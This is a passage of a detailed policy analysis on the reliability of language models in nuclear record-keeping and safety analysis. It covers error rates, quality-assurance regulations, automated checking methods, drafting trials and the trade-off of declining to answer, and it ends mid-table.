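SPAR-H, a later NRC method from 2005, starts with error rates of 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action and 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem, and raises them for stress, poor training and other difficulties. Many of the handbook's numbers rest on expert judgement and could be wrong by a factor of three or more. The handbook's tasks also come from control-room work. The closest to writing a record is copying a number, and none resembles summarising a weapons report.

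With those reservations, a language model that gets 0.1 per cent of its statements wrong would be about as reliable as a careful person copying figures. That's a good argument for using one, because refusing a tool that makes some errors while accepting a clerk who makes more would make the records worse.

A fair comparison between a model and a clerk counts the errors that remain after checking. Suppose a clerk gets 0.2 per cent of entries wrong and a reviewer misses a tenth of those errors, so that 0.02 per cent of entries stay wrong. If a model gets only 0.1 per cent wrong, but its errors are so plausible that the reviewer misses three in ten, the final record is worse, with 0.03 per cent of entries still wrong.

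### One error, many records

A lower average error rate is also less reassuring when errors occur together. Suppose clerks prepare the replacement dates for one part on each of the Air Force's 400 Minuteman missiles, and each date has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. On average, 0.4 dates will be wrong. If the errors are independent, there is practically no chance that 40 missiles will have wrong dates.

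Now suppose a model's average error rate is half that, 1 in 2,000, but all its errors have the same cause. Perhaps it occasionally reads the day as the month for the whole list. The average number of wrong dates falls to 0.2, but there is now a 1 in 2,000 chance that all 400 are wrong. That could leave every missile with a part past its expiry date, so a commander might reasonably prefer the clerks.

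Software components are prone to failing together because copies of a program contain the same faults. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) describe them as particularly susceptible to this in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. Even programs written by separate teams can fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and far more of them failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others for everyone. For example, an illegible scan might mislead a model, its replacement and a human reader.

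Different people can also make the same error because of bad training or a faulty form. Once somebody finds a repeated error, staff can search for every other instance and correct them all, which they can't do with a clerk's unrelated mistakes.

A lower average error rate is enough when each error affects one record, somebody is likely to notice it and the damage is reversible. Drafting emails and suggesting documents for a researcher to read both meet these conditions. It is not enough when one model fills in the same field for a whole missile force, or when an applicant and a regulator rely on the same model. Those uses need both a low error rate and a limit on how many records a single fault can affect.

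### The search for guarantees

If testing can't establish very low error rates, mathematics might. In June 2024 DARPA called for research proposals on this approach. The call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), states that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". DARPA treats the possibility of such guarantees as a hypothesis.

Some teams develop the mathematics and others test its predictions on real models. They start with single problems, move on to classes of problems, and finally ask which model design suits a given class. One suggested tool is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes slightly. This could help keep answers stable when a question is reworded, but even a small change in the output, such as from 54 to 55, can be a serious error.

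For single problems, the goal is to predict a model's test score to within 5 per cent. This would be useful for choosing between models, but it is far too coarse for nuclear records. If a model's true score were 95 per cent, its error rate would be 5 per cent, but a successful prediction could put that rate anywhere from close to zero to almost 10 per cent.

DARPA planned the program as two 18-month phases, running from January 2025 to early 2028. Kitware, which had a $3.7 million contract to build software that tests the other teams' theories, described its work in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* in December 2025. It reported progress on the design but no guarantees. DARPA's research agenda of June 2026 still lists credible prediction of an AI agent's performance as an open problem.

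A proof would also need an exact definition of a correct output. This is possible for a narrow task, such as copying a serial number from one field to another, but much harder for summarizing a report faithfully, because experts can disagree about which details matter. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about ordinary software, where a proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

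### A reliability figure with a part left out

A carefully measured reliability figure can still mislead if it leaves out part of the system. Hayes (2026) makes this criticism of US nuclear command in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. SI 526-01 is a Strategic Command instruction from June 2020 that sets the rules for testing nuclear weapon systems and estimating their reliability. The Nautilus Institute, the research group that Hayes directs, obtained it under freedom of information law.

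The armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to release a weapon in time. But Strategic Command does not include this probability in weapon system reliability, so it is also missing from damage expectancy. The real figures are secret, but in Hayes's example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 per cent of the time. The chance that both go right is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent.

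Keeping the two apart is sensible because a faulty missile and a badly trained crew need different remedies, and the instruction uses the crew figures to find weaknesses and trends. The omission becomes dangerous if a commander mistakes damage expectancy for the chance that an order will succeed.

Hayes also objects that each service chooses its own method for the crew figures, subject to Strategic Command's approval, which makes the figures hard to compare. The released text omits the required test sizes and confidence levels, so an outsider can't even apply the rule of three.

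The tests also take place in peacetime. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that in 27 months the command had never lost its connection to the nuclear forces, but that he could not really explain why the system worked so well. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that record alone would give even odds of another 27 months without a failure, provided conditions stayed the same. In a nuclear war they would not, because explosions would disrupt radio signals and attacks would destroy ground stations. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, who argued that the chance of getting a message through would keep changing during an attack and that no single figure could describe it.

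Hayes fears that precise-looking figures could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. That is possible, but Hayes offers no direct evidence of how presidents interpret such figures. The technical criticism is stronger, because the instruction has no measures for AI, such as how often it raises a false alarm or how it performs when an enemy feeds it misleading data. Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020. If it hasn't, a language model could delay or distort a report on the way to a decision without changing any of the reliability figures that planners use.

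## What nuclear quality rules require of a tool and its output

Testing can't show that a language model is reliable enough for the most serious uses, so a nuclear site also has to control what its staff do with the output. Quality-assurance rules have governed human work in this way for more than fifty years, covering who may prepare a document, who must check it, which version people may use and what evidence they must keep. The main US rules are older than language models and don't mention them, so sites have to work out how the general wording applies.

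### Power reactors

Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets 18 criteria for quality assurance. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added it in 1970, after incidents and near-misses at plants that were becoming more complex. The NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains that the appendix applies to activities that affect safety-related equipment. It covers calculating a safety limit, for example, but not writing an office email.

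Criterion III, on design control, requires engineers to carry the regulations and the plant's design basis correctly into specifications, drawings and procedures. Someone other than the original designer, who may work for the same company, must then check the design, for example by reviewing it, calculating the result in a different way or running a test. If an engineer copies a pressure value from a chatbot into a calculation, the checker has to treat it like any other input.

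Criterion VI, on document control, requires authorised staff to approve documents before release and ensure that the people doing the work have the current version. A chatbot that answers from a superseded revision bypasses this control, because the crew receives an outdated figure without handling the outdated document.

Criterion XVII requires enough records to show how staff did the work and who inspected it. If a figure came from a language model, a sensible record would include the model's version, the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. The criterion is general and doesn't list these items, so a site might keep only the final calculation.

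NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, turns the 18 criteria into detailed requirements. The NRC accepts the 2017, 2019 and 2022 editions, with some exceptions, according to its *Safety Evaluation Reports Concerning the Revised Basis for QA Programs*. Several older plants follow the 1994 edition.

NQA-1 allows engineers to rely on a computer program in a design analysis if they either qualify the program in advance or verify its result every time. To qualify it, they must show that it solves its equations correctly within stated limits and that the equations suit the problem. A language model that drafts a limit has no stated equations to test, so verifying every result is the only realistic option.

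The standard also requires analyses to be detailed enough for a qualified person to check without consulting the author. This requirement is well suited to a language model's drafts, since they have no author to consult.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes a May 2025 executive order that required the agency to revise all its regulations within 18 months. Appendix B is still in force. The August text in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* shows that it now also covers applicants under Part 53, a licensing framework the NRC completed in March 2026.

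In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T as an optional alternative to Appendix B. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists the complaints behind the proposal. Commenters called Appendix B inflexible and pointed out that it does not explicitly address software. Appendix T draws on an international standard, ISO 19443, and would require applicants to control certain software throughout its life, including software in safety equipment and software that engineers use for design analysis or verification.

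A language model that calculates or checks a limit would probably fall under that requirement. One that only drafts the paragraph containing the limit might not, even though it could change the number while rewriting the paragraph.

Only an "nth-of-a-kind" plant, one that closely follows a plant already built and operated, could use Appendix T. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule, so applicants can't use the appendix yet.

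*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a further proposal in September would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. Depending on which records are eliminated, later engineers could have less evidence of how someone arrived at a figure.

### Energy Department sites

Subpart A of 10 CFR 830 is the quality rule for Energy Department nuclear facilities. The headings of its ten criteria almost exactly match those of ten of the eleven general criteria in the proposed Appendix T. The rule requires someone other than the designer to verify a design before anyone approves or uses it.

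The Department of Energy adds detail in its order 414.1. Edition D replaced edition C in 2011, but a site must follow whichever edition its contract requires. One of the department's review protocols, for instance, uses edition C and the 2004 edition of NQA-1.

Edition D has special requirements for "safety software", which includes programs that run safety equipment, analyse hazards, help design a facility or support the administration of its safety controls. Sites must keep an inventory of these programs and manage their risks, versions, testing and user training. An engineer who asks a chatbot to choose the inputs for an accident analysis is using it as hazard-analysis software, so it arguably belongs in the inventory. It probably doesn't if the engineer only asks it to shorten a paragraph. A site that classifies the chatbot only once, when buying it, will miss this difference in use.

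### Weapons

The Pentagon's four public standards for nuclear surety require positive measures to prevent deliberate unauthorized arming or launch, inadvertent arming or launch, and a nuclear yield in an accident, and to keep weapons secure. They set goals for a whole weapon system and do not specify how staff should check a document.

The Air Force requires certification for equipment and software that crews use with nuclear weapons, and it keeps a master list of what has passed. For the most critical missile software, an independent team also searches the code for faults or malicious changes that could contribute to an unauthorised launch. No team could inspect a language model's billions of internal numbers in the same way, so qualifying one for that role would be very difficult.

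An agent that displays Minuteman maintenance data would probably face much lighter requirements because it would not connect to the missile. Crews must still follow approved technical orders, so they could not treat the agent's repair instructions as authoritative. But an approved order can tell a crew to replace a part by its expiry date, and the crew could get that date from the agent.

The directors of the three weapons laboratories assess the warheads in the stockpile each year and report on their safety and reliability. The law requires each director to use a "red team" of experts to challenge the findings. If a language model found or summarised some of the evidence, the red team would need the original documents, because a summary could give it the same omissions as the team it is meant to challenge.

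### Grading and qualification

Under the graded approach, organizations check work more thoroughly where a failure would do more harm. Contractors at Energy Department sites must document their reasons for any grading. They may not use the graded approach when implementing technical safety requirements, which are a facility's binding operating limits and controls. The NRC (2015) does not require reactor applicants who have sorted their equipment by risk to specify quality controls for items with low safety significance.

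Staff need to grade each use of a language model separately, because the same chatbot can improve an email and draft a test plan. A site could reasonably allow both uses, but only the test plan needs an independent check.

A company can also buy a product from a supplier that has no nuclear quality programme, through a process called commercial-grade dedication. The company identifies the product's critical characteristics and verifies them. For a bolt, these might be its dimensions and hardness. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, calls such approaches effective but says they may not be the most efficient way to expand the supply chain.

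Dedication could work for a language model that only copies serial numbers from a form, because the buyer could test it on thousands of cases. It would work much less well for an open-ended task such as summarising a hazard analysis.

### From a draft to a usable limit

In a hypothetical case, an Energy Department facility stores plutonium metal, and an engineer asks a language model to draft a limit on how much one room may hold. The analysis assumes a fire and allows at most 0.5 grams of breathable plutonium to escape. If the engineer assumes that the building holds nothing back,

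limit = allowed release / release fraction

The release fraction is the share of the plutonium that the fire turns into breathable airborne particles. Suppose it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for burning metal and 6 × 10⁻⁵ for heated oxide powder. The system retrieves the powder figure from the analysis of another room, and the model drafts a limit of

0.5 g / (6 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 8,300 g

The metal figure would have given 2,000 grams. The model's arithmetic is right, but the limit is about four times too high. Before anyone may use it, staff have to go through these steps:

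| Step | Energy Department site | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that each input is right for this room | 10 CFR 830, design | Appendix B, Criterion III |
| Qualify the software, or verify this result another way | Order 414.1D and NQA-1 | NQA-1 |
| Have a second qualified person verify the work | 10 CFR 830, design | Appendix B, Criterion III |
| Obtain government approval | The department approves the technical safety requirement | The NRC amends the licence, if the limit is in the technical specifications |
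| Release the approved version and control later changes | 10 CFR 830, documents and records | Appendix B, Criterion VI |
| Keep the calculation and the evidence of checking | 10 CFR 830, documents and records | Appendix B, Criterion XVII |

A verifier who only repeats the division will get 8,300 grams and approve the wrong limit. Under NQA-1, design reviewers must also ask whether the author selected the inputs correctly. A verifier who goes back to the source to answer this will see that it concerns powder and catch the error.

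If the room held assembled weapons, the work would also need a separate nuclear explosive safety study by an independent group.

### Where a language model fits badly

A language model can give different answers to the same input, whereas engineers normally expect a conventional accident-analysis program to give the same answer each time. Software settings reduce the variation but don't always remove it, especially when an outside company hosts the model. The variation hardly matters for the plutonium limit, because staff can save one draft, verify it and control that document from then on. It matters more for an assistant that every shift consults, because each answer is new and nobody verifies it before the crew reads it.

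Engineers normally verify software by comparing it with a specification, but open-ended writing tasks have no complete specification. A site can partly avoid this problem by splitting a large request into small tasks with checkable answers. The remaining tasks, such as deciding which hazards to include, still need an engineer.

Vendor updates complicate configuration control, the practice of tracking exactly which version of a document or tool is in use. For a RAG system, the configuration includes the model, the prompt, the retrieval settings and the document store. Under NQA-1, a site must retest a program after significant changes to the system it runs on, and must stop routine use of a program it has retired. A vendor can alter a hosted model without changing its name, so the site may not know it needs to retest. The vendor can also retire the model while a document drafted with it still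 has decades of use ahead. A site could avoid both problems by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but it would then miss later improvements.

Correcting the tool is also harder than correcting a person or an ordinary program. Under Criterion XVI of Appendix B, a site must find the cause of a significant quality problem and prevent it from happening again. The site can remove an old schedule that a clerk used by mistake. If a model invented a date, staff can change the prompt and retest the model, but they can't easily show that they have removed the cause.

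### What regulators have said about AI

The NRC commissioned the non-profit Southwest Research Institute to find out where NRC rules conflict with the use of AI. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the researchers examined the NRC's regulatory guides, which explain acceptable ways of meeting its regulations. For each guide, they asked whether AI could be used in the area it covers, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave enough help in evaluating AI.

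Potential gaps were found in 71 guides. The largest of the eight categories was periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides imply that a person does the work. Most of the regulations themselves require only that somebody or something complete an action. The regulations also mostly leave the method of calculation open, but they require physics-based models for emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal.

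In the category on radiation safety, the researchers expected that companies might use language models to track regulations and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. It is unclear whether a report that a model drafts and a professional signs would comply.

The assessment judged the existing guides on safety software adequate for AI, though it said they might need a supplement. That seems optimistic for language models, given how poorly they fit software testing and version control. The assessment also noted that AI raises special problems of testing and documentation. It suggested new guides on issues common to many uses, and systems that detect unusual inputs, flag anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading. In the Idaho trials, such a system might have caught the impossibly high reactor power, but probably not the containment pressure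 that was wrong by one psi.

In September 2024 the NRC published a joint paper on AI principles with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. It offers guidance rather than binding requirements.

Existing British principles may be a stricter test. Under one, an operator "must demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" at its site. An operator could submit a flawless analysis written by a language model and still fail this test if its own staff could not explain the hazards. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) set out general safety duties that apply whatever tools an operator uses.

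### The case for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the US government to forbid generative AI in nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even tiny errors could lead to catastrophe. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make the fuller case in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report the institute published.

Their central argument is that an operator writes a safety analysis for licensing partly to convince the regulator, but mainly so that the people responsible for the plant's risks understand and control them. While writing it, engineers compare designs, ask what could go wrong and discover weaknesses. If a language model writes the analysis, the operator may get the document without understanding the risks.

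Guerra and Khlaaf add that the models are inaccurate. They cite a test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50 per cent, and compare this with reliability rates of 95 to 99 per cent for nuclear systems. They don't expect human review to catch enough of the errors, because automation bias makes convincing text hard to check. They argue that thorough checking would probably take longer than writing the document without AI, and cite as a parallel an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower.

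They also draw on a March 2025 literature review by two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman. The review found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments, and no studies of how such automation affects the people who supervise it. Graydon and Lehman warned that automation could "set the human up to fail".

The accuracy evidence is the weakest part of this case. The factual test measured what models could recall without documents, and its designers chose questions that an earlier model had got wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes. The comparison with 95 to 99 per cent is also doubtful, because a sentence and a safety system fail in different ways. The programming experiment used tools from early 2025 and involved no nuclear documents.

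The argument about understanding does not depend on the error rate. An engineer who works out the plutonium limit learns that it assumes burning metal. If the site later wants to store plutonium in another form, that engineer knows the limit needs recalculating. An engineer who approved a correct limit from a model might not remember the assumption, or might never have noticed it.

This argument doesn't apply equally to every part of a licence application. Typing out site descriptions, lists of references and standard wording teaches people little about safety. A complete ban would also stop an engineer from using a language model to find an old test result that contradicts the application. Guerra and Khlaaf show that some work should stay with engineers, but that supports restricting generative AI rather than banning it.

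Language models also raise security concerns. An attacker could tamper with a model's training data, and a company that hosts a model could gain access to sensitive nuclear designs. Running the model on a site's own isolated computers would reduce the risk of exposing designs, but it would not remove faults already in the model.

### When a draft is only a draft

Developers and laboratories reply that the model only produces a draft. Guerra and Khlaaf quote Lloyd's Register, a ship-classification company working with Microsoft, as promising documents "ready for review and refinement". The NRC describes its tool as an assistant to a human reviewer. The reply has some merit because the quality rules apply to the finished analysis, whatever it started from. Engineers have long started from a template or another plant's application, and those drafts contain wrong numbers too.

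Under both Appendix B and 10 CFR 830, one person does the design work and another verifies it. If a model drafts a plutonium limit and one engineer reviews it, a manager could count the model as the designer and the engineer as the verifier, leaving one person where there used to be two. The engineer who accepts the draft should count as its designer, and a second engineer should still verify it.

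That engineer must also do a designer's work, including choosing the release fraction and knowing why it is right. Developers who promise to save engineers time on such choices are offering more than a draft. Time saved on formatting, searching and routine description is easier to defend, but the estimate from the Idaho drafting trial, that a draft could save half the writing time, doesn't separate these tasks from the analysis.

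Developers can also point to later reviews by the regulator, but recent reforms would narrow some of these. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to focus its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, on novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Appendix T could end NRC oversight of some suppliers, and another part of the same proposal would let operators change certain calculation methods without NRC review if they adopt an approved programme for checking their models.

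An NRC rule completed in October makes it easier for commercial applicants to reuse safety evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has authorised. gHale (2026) reports in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that this is the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, and that the NRC will still evaluate each commercial project independently. Reusing evidence saves work, but an error that a language model introduced into the original analysis could now reach a commercial application in evidence from a reactor the government has already authorised.

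Each reform may be reasonable for a mature design that experts have already examined. But together they leave fewer people who might notice a wrong release fraction after the operator's own engineers have approved it.

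## Checking the output by machine

Tracing every figure in a draft to its source by hand can use up the time a language model saved, so developers have built software to do some of the checking. The Idaho error is useful for comparing the methods. For the Farley plant's containment pressure, the model took 55 psig from a template instead of using the plant's own figure of 54.

### Links to a source

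The simplest program checks whether a cited document exists. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test of 331,809 references that language models had written. Software could match only about half of them to real publications. The researchers inspected 400 of the rejected references by hand and found that the software had correctly rejected 392. This check should be easier in a weapons archive, because the software only has to search one catalogue.

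A cited document can exist and still be irrelevant to the request. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked Idaho's AiVA for the top publications on "micro reactors". It listed four books. One had the wrong author and another does not appear to exist. The other books were about chemical engineering. A check for existence would have removed the invented book but left a list with nothing on nuclear power.

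A real and relevant document may also not contain what the model attributes to it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) covers 14 models that write research reports from web pages. For the strongest models, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to relevant content, but factual accuracy against the cited page was only 39 to 77 per cent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises another benchmark, in which citation accuracy was between 78 and 94 per cent. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show which systems are better, but in both, many working links led to pages that did not support the claim.

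Linking to an exact paragraph makes this easier to notice, because a reader can compare a sentence with a paragraph in seconds. It would not have helped much with the 55 psig, because the link would have led to a real paragraph about containment pressure that included the number 55.

### Whether the passage supports the claim

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts misstatements of a source into nine types. Some change a detail, such as a number or a name, or turn a positive finding into a negative one. Others extend a finding beyond what the source covers, narrow it, or add a claim that the source supports only in part. Suppose a test report says that a seal held at 20°C, and a summary says that the seal passed its tests. The summary has some basis in the report, but it omits the temperature, so an engineer who relies on it might use the seal in the cold.

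Liu and colleagues asked eight language models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to classify 1,453 citations. The models had most trouble with the types that require understanding the source. People make these mistakes too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals that estimated a total quotation error rate of about 25 per cent, with major errors in about 12 per cent.

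One automatic test of support compares each sentence with the source passages, using the same cosine similarity as retrieval, and flags the sentence if no passage is similar enough. This test can miss contradictions. In an example from Lybeck and colleagues, "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog" get a high similarity score.

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) combined similarity with related measures and set the threshold so that the software would catch about 95 per cent of false answers. When ChatGPT had written the false answers, the software also flagged every sound answer, which made it useless. On two other collections of model errors, it flagged 88 and 50 per cent of the sound answers. It did well only on artificial errors, which Sinha had made by swapping the answers to different questions. Unlike those swapped answers, real errors tend to stay on the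 subject.

The alternative is to have a language model read the passage and judge whether it supports the sentence. In Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini caught 67 per cent of the false answers and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the sound ones. If a draft had 1,000 sentences and 10 were false, a model with those rates would flag about 76 sentences, of which 7 would be false. Staff would have far less to read, but about three false sentences would be among the 924 it passed. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and current ones would probably do better.

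Even a judge that perfectly assesses whether a source supports a claim can approve a claim taken from the wrong source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that when a model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, its claims matched their cited sources more often, but citation recall, the share of the right sources that it cited, stayed near 40 per cent. A judge that only compared figures would have approved the 55 psig, though another might have rejected it because of the brackets around the number or because the template did not name Farley.

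### Comparing numbers with a controlled database

A controlled database contains values an organisation has approved. Each entry would give the plant, the quantity, the number, the unit, the conditions under which it applies and the revision it came from. Software can extract the numbers from a draft and compare each with its entry by a fixed rule. The comparison gives the same result every time, so engineers can test it like any other program. It would reject 55 psig for Farley and would have caught the invented leak limit in the Idaho drafting trial.

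The rule has to handle units. A pressure of 54 psig is the same as about 372 kilopascals above outside air pressure, or 68.7 pounds per square inch measured from a vacuum, but a program that compares only the digits would report two conflicts. The rule also needs a tolerance, because people round numbers. If the approved value is 54, the software would reject 55 with a tolerance of 1 per cent but accept it with 2 per cent. Engineers have to choose a tolerance for each quantity, and for a safety limit they may want none.

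Identifying what a number describes is harder. "The containment pressure" could mean the design pressure or the highest pressure calculated for an accident. If the software looks up the wrong entry, it can reject a correct figure or approve a wrong one. The software also has nothing to compare when a sentence contains no number, as in the Idaho draft's false statement that the design conditions "have been reviewed".

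### Consistency

Software can also check for conflicts between parts of a document. If one chapter gives the design pressure as 54 psig and another gives 55, at least one is wrong, and the software can flag both without an approved value to compare them with. An engineer then has to find out which, if either, is right. If the model wrote the same wrong value in both chapters, this check would miss the error.

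Users can apply the same idea to a model's answers by asking a question several times in different words. Lybeck and colleagues tried this as a simple way to help nuclear staff judge and explain a model's output. They asked AiVA three times for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors, and got 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. The answers agree well and are about right at room temperature. At 2,000°F the true figure is about 125 gigapascals, but AiVA's answers didn't mention temperature until the researchers asked what mattered most in determining the stiffness. Asking a model what information is missing takes little effort and can reveal an assumption.

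A sharper check is to ask a model about both a statement and its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) includes the example "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If a model accepts both, software can detect the mistake without an answer key. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check misses the error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the cases in which two models both accepted a false statement.

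### Drafting with guardrails

Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, in *From Data to Evidence*, combine most of these methods in a system for writing reactor safety analysis reports. The three Idaho researchers presented it in 2026 and based it on three requirements:

- **Traceability:** every factual claim must lead back to a particular place in a particular document.
- **Consistency:** a value such as the reactor's power must be the same throughout the report.
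- **Completeness:** each section must cover every topic that NRC guidance lists for it.

The system splits documents at their headings so that the discussion of a subject stays together. Each passage keeps a label with its document, page, section and date of entry, and a code calculated from its text that changes if anyone alters the text. The system searches for passages by both similarity and ordinary keywords; a keyword search would have found "MSLB" at Farley. It uses older versions of a document only if the current ones don't have enough evidence.

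Before the model writes a section, the software checks whether a passage has been found for each required topic. The model must cite a passage for every factual claim and insert a visible marker where evidence is missing. The software then compares each sentence with the passages and flags those with a similarity below 0.30. A second copy of the language model can judge the flagged sentences. This order is a weakness because the second copy never checks a false sentence that resembles its source closely enough to pass the similarity test.

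Mandelli and colleagues tried the system on a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using about 140 documents. It produced a draft of 53 sections in about 90 minutes, and the language model wrote 47 of them. Twenty-eight of those 47 sections had markers for missing information, 201 in all. Mandelli and colleagues regard the markers as a success, since a human author's smooth prose might hide a gap. That is a fair point, but a marker can also mean that the search missed a document the system already had.

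The consistency check found three conflicts. Two chapters gave different figures for the reactor's power, one of which predated a licence amendment. Two sections gave different coolant flows, measured under different conditions, so both may have been right. The third conflict was over the core's excess reactivity, a measure of how strongly the chain reaction could grow with the control rods out. The software compares values as text and doesn't convert units, so it would report a conflict between 500 psi and 3.45 megapascals, which are the same pressure.

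Some sections failed in obvious ways. Three repeated themselves, one for more than 180,000 characters, and another stopped because the retrieved passages were too long for the model. The more serious errors were easier to miss. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium, and another left out the fuel's unusual composition of uranium oxide in polyethylene. In both cases the system had retrieved general NRC guidance for other types of reactor. The results table lists four critical factual errors, but the text describes only these two.

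A review after the run found the fuel errors, but Mandelli and colleagues don't report whether the similarity check had flagged them. The check may well have passed the first error, because a sentence about highly enriched fuel would resemble guidance about highly enriched fuel.

The researchers then changed the instructions for nine sections, drafted them again and reported that no unsupported claims remained. This shows they could fix errors they already knew about. To find out how many errors the system misses, they could plant 100 false statements in a draft and count how many the checks catch, then repeat the test on a reactor for which nobody has adjusted the instructions.

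### The Everstar demonstration

In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced the results of a larger conversion by Gordian, a drafting tool from the company Everstar. Gordian started from a preliminary documented safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, in the form the department uses to authorise demonstration reactors. It turned this into a 208-page document equivalent to part of an NRC licence application. The conversion took one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people.

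According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the output was chapter 5 of an application. Gordian also drew on NRC documents, federal regulations, and the safety analyses for the Idaho site and its small-reactor test site, DOME. Experts had written instructions for the model to use only cited material and to check its own work.

An expert evaluated the document for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. The department announced that the document showed quality, rigour and depth. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the reviewer's verdict was more modest: "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that still has to go through review. Neither account gives the number of errors or the time the expert spent, so the comparison of one day with several weeks leaves out the time spent checking.

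The spokesperson said Gordian identified information that was missing, derived or inconsistent across the source documents, but gave no examples. The tool did not always distinguish a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 5 to 6 megapascals and must never exceed 7. A draft that gives 7 as the top of the normal range removes the margin between ordinary operation and the limit. The source contains both the number and the unit, so a link to it or a simple comparison of numbers would not reveal the mistake. A controlled database could reveal it if the database stored the two values as different quantities and the software identified which one the sentence referred to.

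The Department of Energy describes Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred". This claim is too strong, because Gordian uses a generative model to write from retrieved passages and can confuse a limit with a range.

The team's near-term priority is a review tool that would document discrepancies systematically and help resolve them. If it records which of two conflicting sources an engineer chose, and why, later readers can question the choice. The department also plans an agent to compare drafts with NRC guidance, and a scoring system that grades confidence in Gordian's work. Engineers need to know which sentences might be wrong, so a single grade for 208 pages would be of limited use to them.

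### The price of declining to answer

The markers in Mandelli's drafts are a form of abstention, where a system declines to answer because it lacks grounds for an answer. Abstention makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves more work for people. Two numbers describe this trade-off: the share of questions the system answers and the error rate among those answers.

In a hypothetical archive, staff ask a tool 1,000 questions. The tool gives each answer a confidence score, and the archive sets the minimum score an answer needs to be shown.

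| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Questions left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 32 | 4% | 200 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 500 |
| 99% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 800 |

Raising the minimum from 80 to 95 per cent prevents 27 wrong answers. Staff then have 300 more questions to answer, 273 of which the tool would have got right. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, or nearly two hours for each error prevented. Raising the minimum again to 99 per cent takes another 50 hours and prevents four more errors, at more than 12 hours each. That could be worth the time for the expiry date of a warhead component, but it would not be for most office questions.

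The trade-off is this favourable only if the confidence figures separate good answers from bad ones. To detect excessive caution, testers should include questions whose answers are definitely in the archive and count how often the tool declines to answer them.

### When two checks miss the same error

No single check catches everything, so a natural response is to use two. If each misses 10 per cent of errors, 1 per cent will escape both, but only when their misses are independent. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula:

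escape rate = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same errors. The first term is the result of simple multiplication, and the second is the extra overlap. With two 10 per cent checks and a correlation of 0.3, the escape rate is

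0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × √0.09 × √0.09 = 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037

or 3.7 per cent. For an archive with 2,000 wrong summaries, the difference looks like this:

| Correlation | Share of errors that escape both checks | Wrong summaries that remain |
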